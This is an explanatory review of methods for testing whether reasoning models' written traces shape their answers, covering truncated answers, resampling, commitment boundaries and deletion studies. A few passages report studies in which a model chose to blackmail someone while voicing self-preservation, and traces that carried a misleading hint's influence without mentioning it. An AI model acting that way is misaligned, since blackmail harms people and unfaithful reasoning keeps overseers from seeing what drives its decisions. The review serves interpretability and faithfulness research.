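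Reasoning also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Between no trace and the full trace, the models went from right to wrong on 7–11% of GPQA Diamond questions (about 14 to 22 questions) and 4–5% of MMLU-Pro questions. Ballon and colleagues suggest that long reasoning sometimes leads models to wrong answers on harder questions. Some of the initial correct answers were probably lucky guesses that the model later abandoned. A random guess is right a quarter of the time on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, but only a tenth of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. This could also help explain why more answers went from right to wrong on GPQA Diamond.

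One model, Qwen3-8B, put a LaTeX command for boxing an answer in 27% of its traces. This formatting problem pushed its truncated answer towards option A, and its accuracy dropped over the last tenth of the trace. Some of its apparent losses may therefore come from how its answers were collected. For the models generally, confidence rose along the trace for both wrong and correct answers.

### When one model inherits another's mistake

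Ballon and colleagues also gave one model's unfinished traces to another model, usually a stronger one. The second model either answered at once or continued reasoning first. They used only questions on which the first model's truncated answer was wrong at that point. The rescue rate is the share of these questions that the second model answered correctly, and the anchoring rate is the share on which it repeated the first model's wrong answer.

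| Test and condition | Rescue, 20% of trace (%) | Rescue, 80% of trace (%) | Anchoring, 20% of trace (%) | Anchoring, 80% of trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, immediate answer | 20.8–34.1 | 16.4–24.6 | 27.5–50.7 | 50.2–66.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, free continuation | 42.9–68.1 | 25.5–50.3 | 15.3–33.2 | 30.1–56.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, immediate answer | 13.9–29.5 | 9.2–23.9 | 28.3–42.2 | 56.6–74.8 |
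| MMLU-Pro, free continuation | 46.4–69.4 | 21.2–45.4 | 14.2–23.9 | 40.2–60.3 |

On GPQA Diamond, all the second models that had to answer immediately after 80% of a misleading trace scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. The text seems to have led them towards a particular wrong option. But the models may share misconceptions, and the questions the first model still got wrong after 80% of its trace are probably harder than those it got wrong after 20%. Both would raise the anchoring rate even if the text had no effect.

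Averaged over the four cut points, free continuation raised the rescue rate by 16 to 43 points, depending on the test and the pair of models. Text can therefore push a model towards an error without preventing it from recovering.

### Reading a trace and writing one

These experiments measure how a model responds to an inserted trace, but they do not directly show whether the model relied on the text while writing it. Inserting a model's own trace restores its hidden states along with the words, including any computation at those positions not expressed in the words. The random, swapped and shuffled controls disrupt both the words and the hidden states, so the gain of 18 to 33 points is compatible with both the latent and text hypotheses. Giving the trace to a different model separates the hypotheses better, because that model receives only the text.

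The controls also put a model in a situation it would almost never reach by itself. The model might do badly with a swapped trace because the trace's content is irrelevant, or because the sudden change of subject disrupts its processing.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of inserted text depends on its source. The researchers used scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone, and added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern to its reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. When the researchers instead resampled the model's own next sentence until it had the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely. Experiments that insert text from elsewhere can therefore underestimate how much a model's own words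 influence it.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the text. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, inserted the trace up to a given sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times.

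The model reached the hinted answer more often as the researchers inserted more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. Since the hint had been removed, it could influence the model only through the written steps. This is some of the best evidence that the content of a trace moves a model, although the researchers selected both the questions and the traces for a strong effect. It also shows how hard that content can be to interpret, because the text passed on the influence of a hint it never mentioned.

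### Deleting half the trace

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, tested how much of the content the model needs by randomly deleting tokens from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on the MATH-500 problems. With the full traces, which averaged 3,529 tokens, the model solved 92.8% of the problems. Deleting 30% of the tokens lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and with half deleted the model still solved 90.6%. Deleting half of the steps also had little effect.

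Repetition explains part of this. If the answer is a single token that appears five times in a trace, and each token has an even chance of deletion, at least one copy survives with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The model also wrote its final response freely, so it could repair missing steps there. And it may not have needed the trace for many of the problems. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 66.7% of MATH-500 with its reasoning skipped and a limit of 1,024 tokens.

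The type of content may matter too. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled traces from different sentences and found that sentences about planning or uncertainty influenced the outcome more than calculations or recalled facts. A model can often redo a missing calculation, but losing a plan may lead it to take a different approach. A finer test would change individual numbers in the trace, and the result could depend on whether the model has already settled on an answer.

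The deletion results count against a strict text hypothesis, in which the model needs every written step. They fit a looser version in which it needs the main content in roughly the right order. The looser version would also explain why shuffling did so much more damage in Ballon and colleagues' experiments, although their models had to answer with a single letter. The latent hypothesis fits the deletion results equally well, since a model might rebuild a useful internal state from fragments. The compute hypothesis fits only if the important computation happened while the model was writing the trace, because removing half the positions afterwards made so little difference.

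Jiang and colleagues then replaced the entire trace with 256 vectors, which a small separate network computes in a single pass. With these vectors and a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 59.6% on five tests, compared with 56.0% for written reasoning under the same limit. With 4,096 tokens, written reasoning averaged 69.6%. It then tied with the vector method at 91.0% on GSM8K, but led by 90.1% to 78.2% on MATH-500 and by 56.8% to 44.4% on GPQA. This roughly fits the argument about depth, since a single pass can replace written steps on easy problems but cannot build on its own results when a problem needs many steps in sequence.

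## How truncated answers are taken and recorded

Experiments that shuffle, swap or delete text mostly test a trace as a whole. To find out what each part contributes, researchers cut the trace at many points and make the model answer at each one.

### Early answering

Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used an influential early version of this method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to detect post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is already inevitable. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests, and generated 100 traces per question, with an average of four sentences each. They cut each trace to nothing, then to its first sentence, then to its first two, and so on. After each cut, they asked for the single most likely answer in a new user turn and checked whether it matched the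 answer after the full trace.

The area over the curve (AOC) sums up each test in one number. On a graph of the match rate against the share of the trace the model received, it is the area between the curve and 100%. If cutting the trace short never changes the answer, the AOC is 0. If the match rate rises in a straight line from 40% with no trace to 100% with the full trace, the AOC is 0.30.

| Test | AOC | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
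|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

On the three science tests, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the model relied heavily on its written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others. They also found that larger models wrote less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied.

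The AOC measures how often the answer changes, not how much the reasoning helps. On LogiQA the traces often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have spoiled nearly as many answers as they corrected. A low AOC can also simply mean that the questions are easy. The model got 96% of ARC Easy right with no trace at all, which left little room for the answer to change. Still, the ranking of the tests does not seem to be an artifact of cutting the traces short. When the researchers instead put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there, the eight tests came out in almost the same order.

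### The current procedure

Reasoning models put their traces between markers, and the current procedure makes use of them:

1. Let the model answer the question normally, and save the whole trace.
2. Split the trace into n pieces. Prefix 0 is the question alone, and prefix i is the question plus the first i pieces.
3. Add a stopping suffix to the prefix. It usually contains the marker that closes the reasoning and often the first few characters of an answer.
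4. Run the model, and record either its answer or its probabilities for all the possible answers.
5. Discard the answer, and repeat from step 3 with the next prefix.

The truncated answers form the answer trajectory A_0, A_1, …, A_n. None of them becomes part of a later prefix, so one odd answer cannot affect the ones after it.

Papers use different suffixes. For Qwen3 models, Ballon and colleagues add a sentence about the user's limited time and then the closing marker, and they got similar results with the marker alone. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* also includes the start of the answer format in its suffix. The suffix ends where the letter belongs for a multiple-choice question, inside an open LaTeX box for a numerical question, and where the tool's name belongs for a choice between software tools.

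Without such an opening, some models keep reasoning after the marker. In a polynomial problem described in *OS-Pruner* (2026), R1-Distill-Qwen-7B recalled how to multiply polynomials in its trace but left the rest of the work, including the answer, for its reply. The gpt-oss-20b model, by contrast, consistently gave only an answer. Another solution is to discard replies that resume reasoning, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does. This keeps further reasoning out of the data, but it probably removes the prefixes at which the model was least ready to answer.

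The choice of suffix can matter a lot. *VERS* (2026) compares two ways of getting an answer from the same prefixes on 387 questions. Bare answers in a box were right 39.5% of the time, compared with 49.4% when the reasoning was closed and the model wrote out a reply. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) concludes that its own suffix matters little, because answers with and without it agreed on correctness in 85.7% of cases. They still disagreed in one case out of seven, and the comparison covers only cases in which the model also answered without the suffix.

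### Where to cut

Cutting after every sentence gives a detailed series but takes many runs. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences. Ballon and colleagues cut at every tenth of the trace, which takes only eleven runs and makes long and short traces easy to compare. But such a cut can fall anywhere, even inside a number. In one of their published examples, the 10% prefix breaks off at "density approx 5", partway through 5.5. A percentage cut also requires a finished trace, so a program cannot use it to decide when to stop a model that is still reasoning.

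Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, use truncated answers to decide when a model can stop reasoning. When the model writes a word like "Wait", which often opens a new line of thought, their program replaces the word with a request for an answer. If the model's confidence in that answer is above a threshold, the reasoning ends there. Otherwise, the program goes back and lets the reasoning continue. These are sensible places to stop, but cutting only there gives no information about what happens partway through a long calculation.

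A compromise is to cut the trace at natural boundaries and report the cuts nearest each tenth of the trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* does this, using headings, sentences and single arithmetic steps as the boundaries.

### One answer or all the probabilities

With multiple-choice questions, a single run gives the probability of every option, because each option is one token. Ballon and colleagues also record how much probability goes to tokens that are not option letters, which helps check whether the suffix worked.

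Recording the probability of each option, as well as the chosen letter, shows how large a switch is. The letter changes from C to D whether C falls from 51% to 49% or from 99% to 1%, with D holding the rest. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) therefore follows the probability of the final answer from step to step.

Longer answers are harder, because their probability is the product of the probabilities of their tokens. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* avoids the problem by keeping only numerical questions whose correct answer is a single token. Yang and colleagues use an average instead:

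C = (1/n) Σ_i max_a p(a_i = a)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, and each term is the probability of the likeliest token at that position. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, C is 0.70, although the probability of the whole answer is only 0.45. The average doesn't penalise long answers, which makes it a reasonable confidence score, but it is not the probability that the model would give that answer.

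If the researcher records only one answer per prefix, the decoding method also affects how often the recorded answer changes. Suppose that at all ten prefixes of a trace, the model answers C with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gives C every time. With sampling, consecutive answers differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the series will have about four switches on average, even though the probabilities stay the same.

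*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* found that using sampled instead of greedy answers changed accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. However, sampling can make each individual series of answers noisier even when accuracy over many questions stays the same. *Thought Anchors* reduces this noise by sampling 100 truncated answers after every sentence.

### When two answers count as the same

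To count switches, a program must check whether two answers are the same. This is easy for option letters. In mathematics, 1/2, 0.5 and 50% may all be the same answer, so researchers need a verifier, a program that checks whether two expressions are equal. For less regular outputs, they can use a second language model. Macar and colleagues, for example, used one to sort responses to their blackmail scenarios into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

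*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* also studies models that write search queries. It turns each query into a vector with a sentence encoder and counts two queries as the same if their cosine similarity is above 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 26 degrees. If the query's vector turned by 25 degrees in the same direction at each of three successive prefixes, the program would record no switch, even though the last query would be 75 degrees from the first, with a cosine similarity of only 0.26. Comparing every query with the final one would catch this drift. It could still miss the difference between two queries that differ only in a year, because an encoder may place them very close together even though they are searches for different facts.

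### Measuring an answer trajectory

Suppose a trace has nine sentences and the truncated answers at prefixes 0 to 9 are C C B C C D D D D D. This sequence is invented, but its pattern follows an illustration in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, which defines most of the measures below. The convergence ratio comes from *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025).

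| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Number of switches | How many times A_i ≠ A_{i+1} | 3 |
| Last switch | The largest i for which A_i ≠ A_{i+1}, or −1 if the answer never changes | 4, meaning between prefixes 4 and 5 |
| Transient flips | How many times the answer changes and then returns after at most k prefixes (k = 3 by default) | 1, from C to B and back |
| Answer convergence ratio | The first prefix from which the answer never changes again, divided by n | 5/9, or 0.56 |

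Two of the three switches belong to the transient flip. Hold-for-k smoothing removes such flips by keeping the old answer until a new one has appeared k times in a row:

Ã_i = A_i if the last k answers, up to and including A_i, are all the same; otherwise Ã_i = Ã_{i−1}

With k = 2, and the first answer as the starting value, the series becomes:

| Prefix | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
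| Truncated answer | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| After hold-for-2 | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D |

Only one switch is left, at prefix 6. The smoothing uses only past answers, so a program can apply it while the model is still reasoning. However, it registers every real switch k − 1 prefixes late.

Smoothing can also move the last switch much earlier. In the series C D D D D D D B D D, the single B gives a convergence ratio of 8/9, which hold-for-2 smoothing lowers to 2/9. One odd answer near the end can thus determine whether a trace seems to settle late or early. This matters in practice because smoothing lowered the average number of switches for Qwen3-4B on numerical questions from 7.15 to 1.64.

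The spacing of the cuts has a similar effect. At prefixes 0, 3, 6 and 9, the original series is C C D D, with one switch and no flip. The number of switches is therefore hard to compare across studies with different spacings. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* reports that its count of traces that are correct early and wrong at the end also depends on how often the researchers ask for an answer.

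To estimate how much computation could be saved, researchers count the tokens after the last switch. If each of the nine sentences has 20 tokens, the answer in the original series settles after 100 tokens and the remaining 80 do not change it. But nobody can identify the last switch until the trace is complete, so a live system has to use a rule such as Liu and Wang's, which stops the model once it has given the same answer k times in a row. In the example, this rule would stop at prefix 1 with the answer C if k = 2, and at prefix 7 with D if k = 3. *VERS* uses a stricter threshold and counts an answer as settled when four in a row agree. A run of equal answers is only evidence of commitment, since commitment requires that the answer never change again.

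The measures also compare the truncated answer with different things. Liu and Wang compare it with the model's own final answer, so they don't need to know the correct one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* checks whether the truncated answer is correct, and whether it stays correct at every later boundary. If the correct answer in the example is C, then by the second measure the model could already give it at prefix 0 but never commits to it. By Liu and Wang's measure, it commits to D at prefix 5.

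### The answer now and the answer later

In free continuation, the model finishes its reasoning without a stopping suffix. Repeating this many times from the same prefix, which researchers call resampling, gives a distribution over eventual answers.

The most common answer can differ between the two methods. Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The correct answer is £100. A model's trace begins by adding 20% to £80 to get £96, and the researcher cuts it there. Of 100 truncated answers, 95 might be £96. But if the model usually checks its work, 70 of 100 free continuations might end on £100, because the model will often find that 20% off £96 is £76.80, not £80.

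Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The truncated answers show what the model can produce from this text without further reasoning, which an operator needs to know before stopping it. To judge whether a particular sentence changed the outcome, an overseer needs the continuations, which show the answer the model is likely to reach if it keeps reasoning from the text. According to *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026), the two methods differ most at early prefixes and converge towards the end of the trace, where the model would stop anyway.

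In an example from *Thought Anchors*, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It is at first on course to answer 20 because it overlooks the leading zero. In sentence 13, it starts to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Truncated answers don't reveal the importance of this sentence, because the calculation that gives 19 has only just begun and a model that must answer immediately cannot use its result.

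Across 20 traces from 10 mathematics problems, calculations changed the truncated answers most, but plans and expressions of uncertainty had more influence on the final answers. A calculation makes the answer available, but the model would probably have done it anyway once it had a plan. The researchers chose problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, so single sentences may have less influence on easier or harder problems.

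The researchers measured a sentence's effect on the eventual answer by comparing continuations that contained it with continuations in which the model wrote something else there. They counted only replacements with a different meaning, because a paraphrase would make an important sentence look unimportant. The model could still make the same point later, so Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. In their blackmail scenarios, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision, although a reader might easily have taken them for the motive.

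### Forks and sampling noise

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled at single tokens. They took one response from GPT-3.5 and, at each token, tried the likely alternatives and generated a batch of continuations from each. If o_t is the distribution of eventual answers before token t, and o_{t,w} is the distribution once that token is w, then

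o_t = Σ_w p(w | x_{<t}) o_{t,w}

where x_{<t} is the text before token t. The forecast before a token is the weighted average of the forecasts after it. Say a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem. If its next step is good with probability 2/3, and a good step raises the chance to 90%, then a bad step must lower it to 0%, since 2/3 × 90% = 60%.

If traces are sampled in the same way as the continuations, the average accuracy of free continuation is therefore the same at every prefix. The average accuracy of truncated answers can vary, and it usually rises along the trace. This rise may only mean that more of the expected work is done, so it does not show that the model has become more likely to finish with a correct answer.

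Individual traces can still change abruptly. In one HotpotQA question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common answer until the 34th token, after which the continuations shifted to a different actress, Mia Sara. Bigelow and colleagues found many such forking tokens, including ones as unremarkable as punctuation marks, and concluded that models are often a single token away from a very different response.

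*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a later study also led by Eric Bigelow, suggests that much of the smaller variation is noise. With up to 1,000 continuations at each position, the distribution was smooth almost everywhere and changed sharply only at a few forks. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations, as independent sampling predicts. For an answer with a true probability of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 continuations, 5 points with 100 and 1.6 points with 1,000. A jump from 40% to 60% between neighbouring sentences could easily be due to chance with 20 continuations, but is very unlikely to be with 1,000.

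Sampling so many continuations takes a lot of tokens. The main dataset for *Forking Fast* took 1.77 billion, for 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters. To reduce the number of continuations needed, the researchers detected the forks and averaged neighbouring positions between them. When there were few continuations, this worked about as well as sampling three to five times as many. At the largest forks, however, averaging was slightly worse than using the raw data. Testing fewer positions also saves tokens, but with gaps of 16 tokens or more the method mostly missed the forks.

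Truncated answers take much less compute than resampling, so it can make sense to use them to choose where to resample. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* took traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and generated four continuations from the first checkpoint in each trace where the truncated answer was correct. At 348 of 379 checkpoints, all four continuations kept the correct answer. This suggests that most of these early answers were fairly stable, but four continuations are too few to show that the model had committed to an answer. If the model had a 10% chance of abandoning the answer in each continuation, all four would still keep it 66% of the time.

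## At what point the conclusion forms

For many questions, a model's truncated answer is the same wherever its reasoning is cut off. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* collected truncated answers after each sentence on multiple-choice questions with four options, mathematics problems with one-token answers, choosing a software tool, and wording a search query. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the study, the answer changed in only 32% of cases. After the answer last changed, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

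The four tasks gave very different results. The table shows them for Qwen3-4B before and after hold-for-k smoothing, which ignores brief changes in the answer.

| Task | Answer never changes, raw (%) | Answer never changes, smoothed (%) | Switches per trace, raw | Switches per trace, smoothed | Tokens after last switch, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6 | 67.0 | 3.59 | 0.61 | 867 |
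| Mathematics | 19.4 | 23.5 | 7.15 | 1.64 | 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5 | 63.0 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 107 |
| Tool selection | 97.7 | 98.8 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 856 |

In mathematics, the answer changed in about three quarters of the traces even after smoothing. The overall figure depends on the mix of tasks, and it was only 32% in large part because the model almost always named the same tool from start to finish in tool selection.

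Both headline figures also fit the smoothed answers better than the raw ones. With every trace weighted equally, the smoothed answer changed in 31% of cases and the raw answer in 37%. The plain average of the four token counts is 756 with smoothing and 549 without. These counts seem to cover only traces in which the answer changed at least once. If they covered all traces, nearly all the tokens in tool selection would come after the last switch, but the reported share is 57%. If so, the count for tool selection is based on about 12 of 1,000 traces but gets a quarter of the weight in the average.

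An answer that never changes may also be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, the model got 5.2% of the questions right, but its raw answer never changed on 39.2%. It must therefore have kept the same wrong answer throughout on at least 34% of the questions. On problems from the 2026 AIME competition, the last raw switch came late, with 16% of the tokens left.

### One large rise

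*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* looks for jumps in the probability of the final answer. The researchers cut traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 after every sentence, on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. If p_i is the probability of the final answer's first token after i sentences, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest one-step rise:

i* = argmax_i (p_i − p_{i−1})

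In the median of 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, the largest rise in probability was 4.6 times the second largest. The probabilities were mostly close to their level without reasoning or their level with the full trace. The researchers conclude that a single sentence usually leads the model to its final answer.

This definition finds a boundary even in a trace whose confidence rises gradually, because any series that rises has a largest rise. The evidence for a real boundary is the 4.6-fold margin, but the margin does not show how much of the total rise happens at the boundary. If the probability rises once by 0.46 and four times by 0.10, the margin is 4.6-fold, yet nearly half of the total rise happens elsewhere.

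A probability can also jump while the support for an answer grows steadily. Suppose the log-odds of the answer, log(p / (1 − p)), rise by 4 with every sentence, from −10 to 10. The probabilities are then:

0.00005, 0.002, 0.12, 0.88, 0.998, 0.99995

The largest rise is 0.76, 6.5 times the next largest, even though every sentence added the same amount to the log-odds. Growth at this rate crosses the whole range in five sentences, so it cannot describe an entire long trace. It could describe a few sentences of calculation that together settle the answer, but the largest-rise rule would attribute the answer to only one of them.

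The boundary sentence may also be the one that states the answer. In the trace about Albert's pizzas, the probability of 48 would very likely jump after "32 + 16 = 48", because the model then only has to copy the number. To find out how often this happens, a researcher has to search the prefix for the answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for other models in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. On school arithmetic, most of the early correct answers came before the trace contained them. On AIME problems, correct truncated answers usually came after the model had written the answer down. So on hard mathematics, the commitment boundary is probably often the point where the model writes the answer.

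In many traces, the model has considerable confidence in other answers before the boundary. Traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500 with at least one such intermediate guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without one. Different traces for the same problem shared most of their guesses. The researchers interpret the guesses as hypotheses that the model considers and then revises, but some may only be partial results. A model that must answer right after "2 × 16 = 32" might well give 32, and it would do so in most traces for that problem, without ever having treated 32 as the final answer.

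### Changing the numbers

The researchers then tested whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it. They took traces from gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 problems and shifted some numbers by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they kept only the text before the boundary and changed numbers in it. In the other, they kept the full trace and changed numbers only after the boundary.

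| Numbers changed (%) | Original answer kept, prefix only (%) | Original answer kept, full trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61 | 95 |
| 50 | 27 | 72 |

The comparison is uneven because the two conditions keep different text. The full trace still contains the intact prefix, which alone was enough to reproduce the original answer in every trace used for the test. The damaged prefix has no text after it that could correct the error. A fairer test would damage the numbers before the boundary and keep the rest of the trace, since the model's later checks might restore the answer.

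The result for the full trace also counts against the paper's description of the later text as "epiphenomenal", or having no effect on the answer. Given only the intact prefix, the model always gave the original answer. When the same prefix was followed by text in which half the numbers were wrong, the model gave a different answer 28% of the time. The later sentences often repeat the answer, so the model may have copied an altered version of it. These sentences seem to add little when they are consistent with the conclusion, but they can still change the answer.

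### Jumps that disappear in an average

Other studies describe the conclusion forming much more gradually. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut short the reasoning traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500. With the first 75% of the trace, the model still solved over 90% of the problems it had solved with the full trace. With the first half, it solved about three quarters of them, and with the first quarter, nearly half. They compare this with theories of human decision-making in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold.

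Their curve is an average over problems, and an average can rise smoothly even when no single trace does. For example, the probability of the final answer could jump from 0 to 1 at 10% of the length of one trace, at 20% of the next, and so on up to the very end of the tenth. The average over these ten traces would rise gradually, by 0.1 at each jump.

| Share of trace (%) | Traces that have jumped | Mean probability |
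|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 70 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.0 |

If ten traces jump from 0 to 1, one trace per step, their mean rises by 0.1 at each step. Ten traces that each gained 0.1 per step would have the same means but different individual values. Halfway through, the jumping traces have five values of 0 and five of 1, while the gradual ones are all at 0.5. The values for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500 look more like those of the jumping traces. Aligning traces at their largest rise before averaging causes the opposite problem, because even random fluctuations would then produce a step in the mean.

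*Oops, Wait* (2026) also reports sudden jumps in the probability of the answer. It places the jump at the point where the average probability over the next four steps most exceeds the average over the previous four, so this method also finds a jump in any trace. "Wait" more often introduced an attempt to revise the reasoning before the jump, and a check after it. But the word alone is weak evidence of whether the conclusion has formed, because *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found such words about equally common before and after its boundary.

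*PACR* (2025) suggests that a conclusion can form both gradually and in jumps within the same trace. Confidence in the correct answer rose more consistently along sound reasoning than along flawed reasoning that reached the same answer, and a few pivotal steps produced especially large gains. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) also found a gradual rise when a model worked through a problem, but confidence was high from early on when the model relied on a shortcut.

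Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test for jumps in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They generated 50 free continuations from each step of a trace and counted how many reached the trace's original answer. They called a rise in this count sudden only if a single step accounted for at least half of it. Among wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode, 59% formed gradually and 24% suddenly. With reasoning mode off, the models in the study reached 48% to 56% of their wrong answers suddenly.

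Some of that difference may come from the size of the steps. Du and colleagues cut traces at blank lines, which gave from dozens to a little over a hundred steps with reasoning mode off, and hundreds or more with it on. Smaller steps make it less likely that a single step covers half the rise. The study also used free continuations, and a gradual rise in those is compatible with a sudden jump in the truncated answer.

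### Which traces a study keeps

The studies also select their traces differently. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* keeps questions that the model can answer without reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* drops traces if the model was already right without reasoning, or if the full trace raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. If a model answers half of its questions without reasoning and settles the rest midway through the trace, the average settling point is 25% of the way through when the first group is kept and 50% when it is dropped.

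That filter also removes nearly all traces that end in a wrong answer, so the commitment boundary mainly describes successful reasoning. Wrong answers may form differently. Du and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B in reasoning mode was likely to reach its eventual wrong answer from the first step in only 12.4% of cases. For models with reasoning mode off, the figure was 1% to 3%.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) suggests the same for multiple-choice questions about images. On questions that the model got wrong, the correct option was slightly ahead before any reasoning, but the wrong option led after the first quarter of the trace and stayed ahead until the end. The wrong option had to take the lead at some point, because the researchers chose only questions that ended in error, so the informative result is how early it did.

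Du and colleagues found that 61% of all responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards with reasoning mode on, compared with 24% with it off. The model may still have needed the later steps to reach the correct answer, because each free continuation let it write out the rest of its reasoning first.

### The same problems in eleven languages

Liu and colleagues gave three reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters the same 250 school arithmetic problems in 11 languages, along with translated AIME problems. At each share r of the trace, a(r) is the accuracy of the truncated answers, and g(r) is the share of the correct ones whose prefix already contains the answer. Their latent reasoning score counts only accuracy that the model could not have obtained by copying:

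LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

For the largest model, the scores compare with the plain area under a(r) as follows.

| Test and language | Area under accuracy curve | Latent reasoning score | Score divided by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| School arithmetic, Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| School arithmetic, Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| AIME, English | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

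The researchers conclude that models reason silently much less well in languages with little training text. But both measures fall whenever a model solves fewer problems, no matter when it solves them. Dividing one measure by the other removes most of this effect, and the gap between languages then disappears. The large model gets fewer answers right in Swahili, but it reaches those answers before writing them at least as often as in English. The gap between easy and hard problems remains.

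Some of the early answers could come from memory, since the English problems have been public for years. To test this, Liu and colleagues took questions that a model had solved without reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each. In English, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of them. About 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, so the 32% figure overstates the role of memory. When they reworded the questions instead, the model still solved 81% without reasoning. Memory probably explains some of the early answers, but not most.

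Training affects when a model writes its answer down. Nemotron-32B, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, had a larger area under its accuracy curve in English, 0.88, but a latent reasoning score of only 0.11. It often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its steps and then kept checking. Any model that writes down its answer as soon as it has one will score low, so the low score does not mean that Nemotron-32B computes less in its hidden states.

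### Decisions to refuse

The decision whether to refuse a request has only two outcomes and usually requires no calculation. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied such decisions in four open reasoning models, using thousands of harmful and harmless requests. An activation probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. A probe given only the word at that position did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply at its end, which suggests that much of the decision forms before the model writes anything.

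Ri and colleagues also cut the traces at every fifth of their length and sampled eight responses from each prefix. The measure 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the responses agree. After the first fifth of the trace, it averaged less than 0.2, roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split. This shows that responses from the same prefix agree, but they could still differ from responses to a later prefix. If all the responses complied after the first fifth and all of them refused at the end, the measure would be 0 both times.

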